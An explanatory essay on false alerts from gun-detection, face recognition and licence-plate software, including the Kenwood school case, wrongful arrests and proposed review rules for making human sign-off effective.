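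The company also said that everyone who received the Kenwood alert was notified of the cancellation. Even if that is true, the notice could help only if recipients read it before they acted.

The district mostly responded with training. In November 2025 it retrained administrators and police, reminded school officers of the after-hours procedure, and told principals to take any concerns to its senior safety or school managers. It also agreed to the inspector general's recommendations to review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The first two would do more good than the training because they change what a principal sees when an alert arrives in the evening.

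Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, quotes their allegation that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students" without protocols against false alerts. The students want damages and a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has tested their claims, and according to the lawsuit, the system is still running at Kenwood.

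### Face matches that are supposed to be only a lead

Many American police forces tell detectives that a face recognition match is only a lead, to be followed up like an anonymous tip. The detective receives the match at once and usually decides how much follow-up is enough.

Detroit has one of the strictest versions of the rule because its police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in 2020, the case Green uses as an example. Software had matched security footage of a shoplifter to an old driving licence photo of Williams. Police put his photo in a lineup, and a security contractor who had seen only the footage picked him out.

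In June 2024 the city settled his lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed to new rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They need independent and reliable evidence against a suspect before they show the suspect's photo to a witness. The city also agreed to audit the cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

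The rule about lineups matters because the witness and the software are liable to make the same mistake, so a witness's pick adds much less evidence than it seems to. Suppose, using invented figures, that witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time and an innocent suspect whom police found without using appearance 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. But face-matching software selects people who look like the culprit. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, a pick raises the odds by only half.

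Police elsewhere have broken their written policies on face recognition. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported on 23 police departments with detailed records of their use of the technology. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against department policy. Near St. Louis, Christopher Gatlin spent more than a year in jail over an attack on a security guard. The guard, who had suffered a brain injury, had picked Gatlin's photo after prompting from detectives. The 23 departments are not a random sample, so their records can't be used to estimate how common such arrests are nationally.

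Laperruque counts at least three cases reported over the past year in which someone spent months in jail after a wrong match. One is the case of Angela Lipps. The others involve a father of ten from Charlotte, who says he lost his home and job because of a mistake by police in Jacksonville, and a woman who has demanded an apology from Maryland police departments.

A judge asked to sign an arrest warrant could enforce the rule, but only if police disclose in the application that software made the identification and what other evidence supports it. Laperruque writes that police hid the technology's role from courts and defendants for years. A Chicago police training slide read, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." A defence lawyer who knows about the search can ask who else the software suggested.

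### Matches sent straight to officers

In New Orleans, police officers received face matches that no trained examiner had seen, although the city's rules required examiners to review them. Under a 2022 ordinance, police could use face recognition to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, but they had to send the image to a state centre, where two examiners had to agree on a match. The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for the live systems it covers.

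The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that officers had been getting live alerts another way since early 2023. Project NOLA, a private non-profit, ran more than 200 cameras with face recognition and sent possible matches to an app on officers' phones. The police superintendent had switched the alerts off in April 2025 while the department checked whether they complied with the ordinance.

The network appealed to police because it was fast, and a person on a street camera may be gone in minutes. In May 2025 it helped state police find a man who had escaped from the New Orleans jail. London's police also act within moments, but they must compare the faces first, and they publish the outcomes. New Orleans officers could compare faces too, but the city lost the trained examiners and the reports from which its council could have learned how often the matches were wrong.

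Representative Thompson says that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement lets a match in the Mobile Fortify app outweigh a birth certificate. If that is right, the problem at the agency may be the rule itself. The Department of Homeland Security, the agency's parent, has defended the app as lawful and said it uses a deliberately high matching threshold. Neither point settles what an officer should do when the app and a document disagree. In an Oregon case reported by 404 Media, officers scanned a detained woman twice and the app returned two different names, both wrong.

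### Reading the plate before the stop

Police in Roseville, California, used much worse software, apparently without causing harm. Carscoops' *This City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* summarises police records obtained by Business Insider. The department analysed 1,427 alerts from its Flock cameras in 2023 and 2024 and found that 71%, or about 1,010, came from misreads. The software repeatedly mistook one driver's plate for a stolen car's because it read a 9 as an 8.

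Flock blames old hardware and the installation, saying Roseville wanted the cameras higher and farther from the traffic than the company recommends.

The city says none of the wrong alerts led to a stop or an arrest, because officers must first verify the plate themselves. This is the city's own account, but it is plausible because an officer only has to read a few characters off the back of the car. If each check took a minute, checking all 1,427 alerts would take about 24 hours of police time over two years. Officers who know that most alerts are wrong also have a good reason to check.

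A requirement to check an alert can still fail when two officers share the job. In 2009 a plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread one digit of Denise Green's plate. The officers asked a dispatcher about the misread number, which did belong to a stolen vehicle. A sergeant farther down the road assumed they had compared the photo with her car, and did not read the whole plate himself. Officers held Green at gunpoint, on her knees and in handcuffs. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a jury could find the stop unreasonable.

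Checking only the plate's characters is also not enough. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police ordered a family with young children out of their car and onto the ground because the car's plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. Aurora later paid the family $1.9 million. An officer therefore has to compare the state and the type of vehicle as well, which takes a few more seconds. These checks don't catch an out-of-date list, such as one that still includes a car the police returned to its owner last week, so a dispatcher also has to check the current record.

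### Rules that make a sign-off count

These failures suggest five rules. The times below are estimates, apart from Kenwood's two minutes.

| Rule | Cost in time | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reviewer gets the alert until someone approves it | About two minutes, at Kenwood's speed | The police receive no calls about unapproved alerts |
| Silence means no action | None if the reviewer answers, otherwise a minute's wait for a substitute | Test alerts at awkward hours get an answer in time |
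| A cancellation reaches every recipient | Seconds, once the alert system connects to police dispatch | In drills, nobody acts on a cancelled alert |
| The approver logs the reasons | Half a minute, or afterwards in an emergency | The reasons name a fact other than the alert, and a second reader agrees |
| The agency counts overrides and outcomes | A few minutes per case, afterwards | The totals match an outsider's sample of police records |

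Under the first rule, the Kenwood principal would have had no picture to forward. The objection to this rule is that a principal can look out of the window or lock the doors, but the reviewer can telephone and ask the principal to do so. Anybody who sees a gun in person should still call the police directly, just as Salt Lake City's shopkeepers can still press the robbery button.

The two-minute delay matters in a shooting. Police took about six minutes to reach Kenwood after the principal's report, and a review would make that about eight. But fewer than 1 in 100 of the forwarded alerts needed the police. If every alert went straight to a patrol car, officers would arrive two minutes sooner when they were needed, and for each of those visits they would make at least 99 unnecessary trips to schools.

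The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes a two-year study, which the state legislature ordered, of ways to detect weapons in schools and report them rapidly to the police. Automatic reporting would be the fastest way, but it would remove human review, the only step that went right at Kenwood. Lawmakers may still be tempted by the two minutes it would save.

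The second rule is hardest to accept for gun alerts, because a reviewer who is driving or asleep could leave a real one unanswered. A district can pass the alert to a substitute if the first reviewer hasn't responded within a minute. If each reviewer misses 1 alert in 20, both will miss 1 in 400, provided their misses are unrelated, which they wouldn't be if both reviewers were in the same meeting. If no reviewer responds to a fraud alert or a face match in an old burglary, the case can wait until Monday.

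*Omnilert Litigation*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, contains the most practical proposals for handling cancellations, though the group represents the students and so is not neutral. It proposes that the system automatically log each cancellation in police dispatch, and that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending anyone and tell officers when a call started with software. Overriding a cancellation would require the designated reviewers' agreement, which would take a telephone call. Bureau of AI suggests that a cancellation also change the original alert wherever it appears, so that a principal who opens it late sees the word "cancelled" across the picture.

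A log of reasons can be very short if the questions are good. Someone reviewing a gun alert could choose between "gun visible", "can't tell" and "no gun". A patrol officer could type the plate number from the photo before seeing the software's reading, which takes ten seconds and prevents the officer from simply agreeing with it. A detective with a face match needs longer, because the log should include the independent evidence that Detroit now requires. Finding that evidence may take days, but the crime has usually already happened, and Lipps spent more than five months in jail after a wrong face match.

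The only way to find out whether detectives obey such a rule is to count the matches they rule out. Some matches are wrong, so a force that properly follows up its leads should have a list of people it ruled out. If every match ends in an arrest, detectives are not checking the matches, unless the software made no mistakes.

A school district can use drills to test the whole process from alert to police call. It sends a test alert, cancels it and checks whether anyone still calls the precinct, where the desk staff know about the test and send nobody. If Baltimore County ran one drill at each of its 165 schools and nothing went wrong, it could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 1.8%. A 1.8% failure rate would still mean 54 mistaken calls to the police among 3,000 cancelled alerts. Drills can reveal a badly designed system, but they will probably miss a failure that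 happens once in several thousand alerts. To find such rare failures, the district would have to compare every cancelled alert with the police call log, which a computer could do each night.
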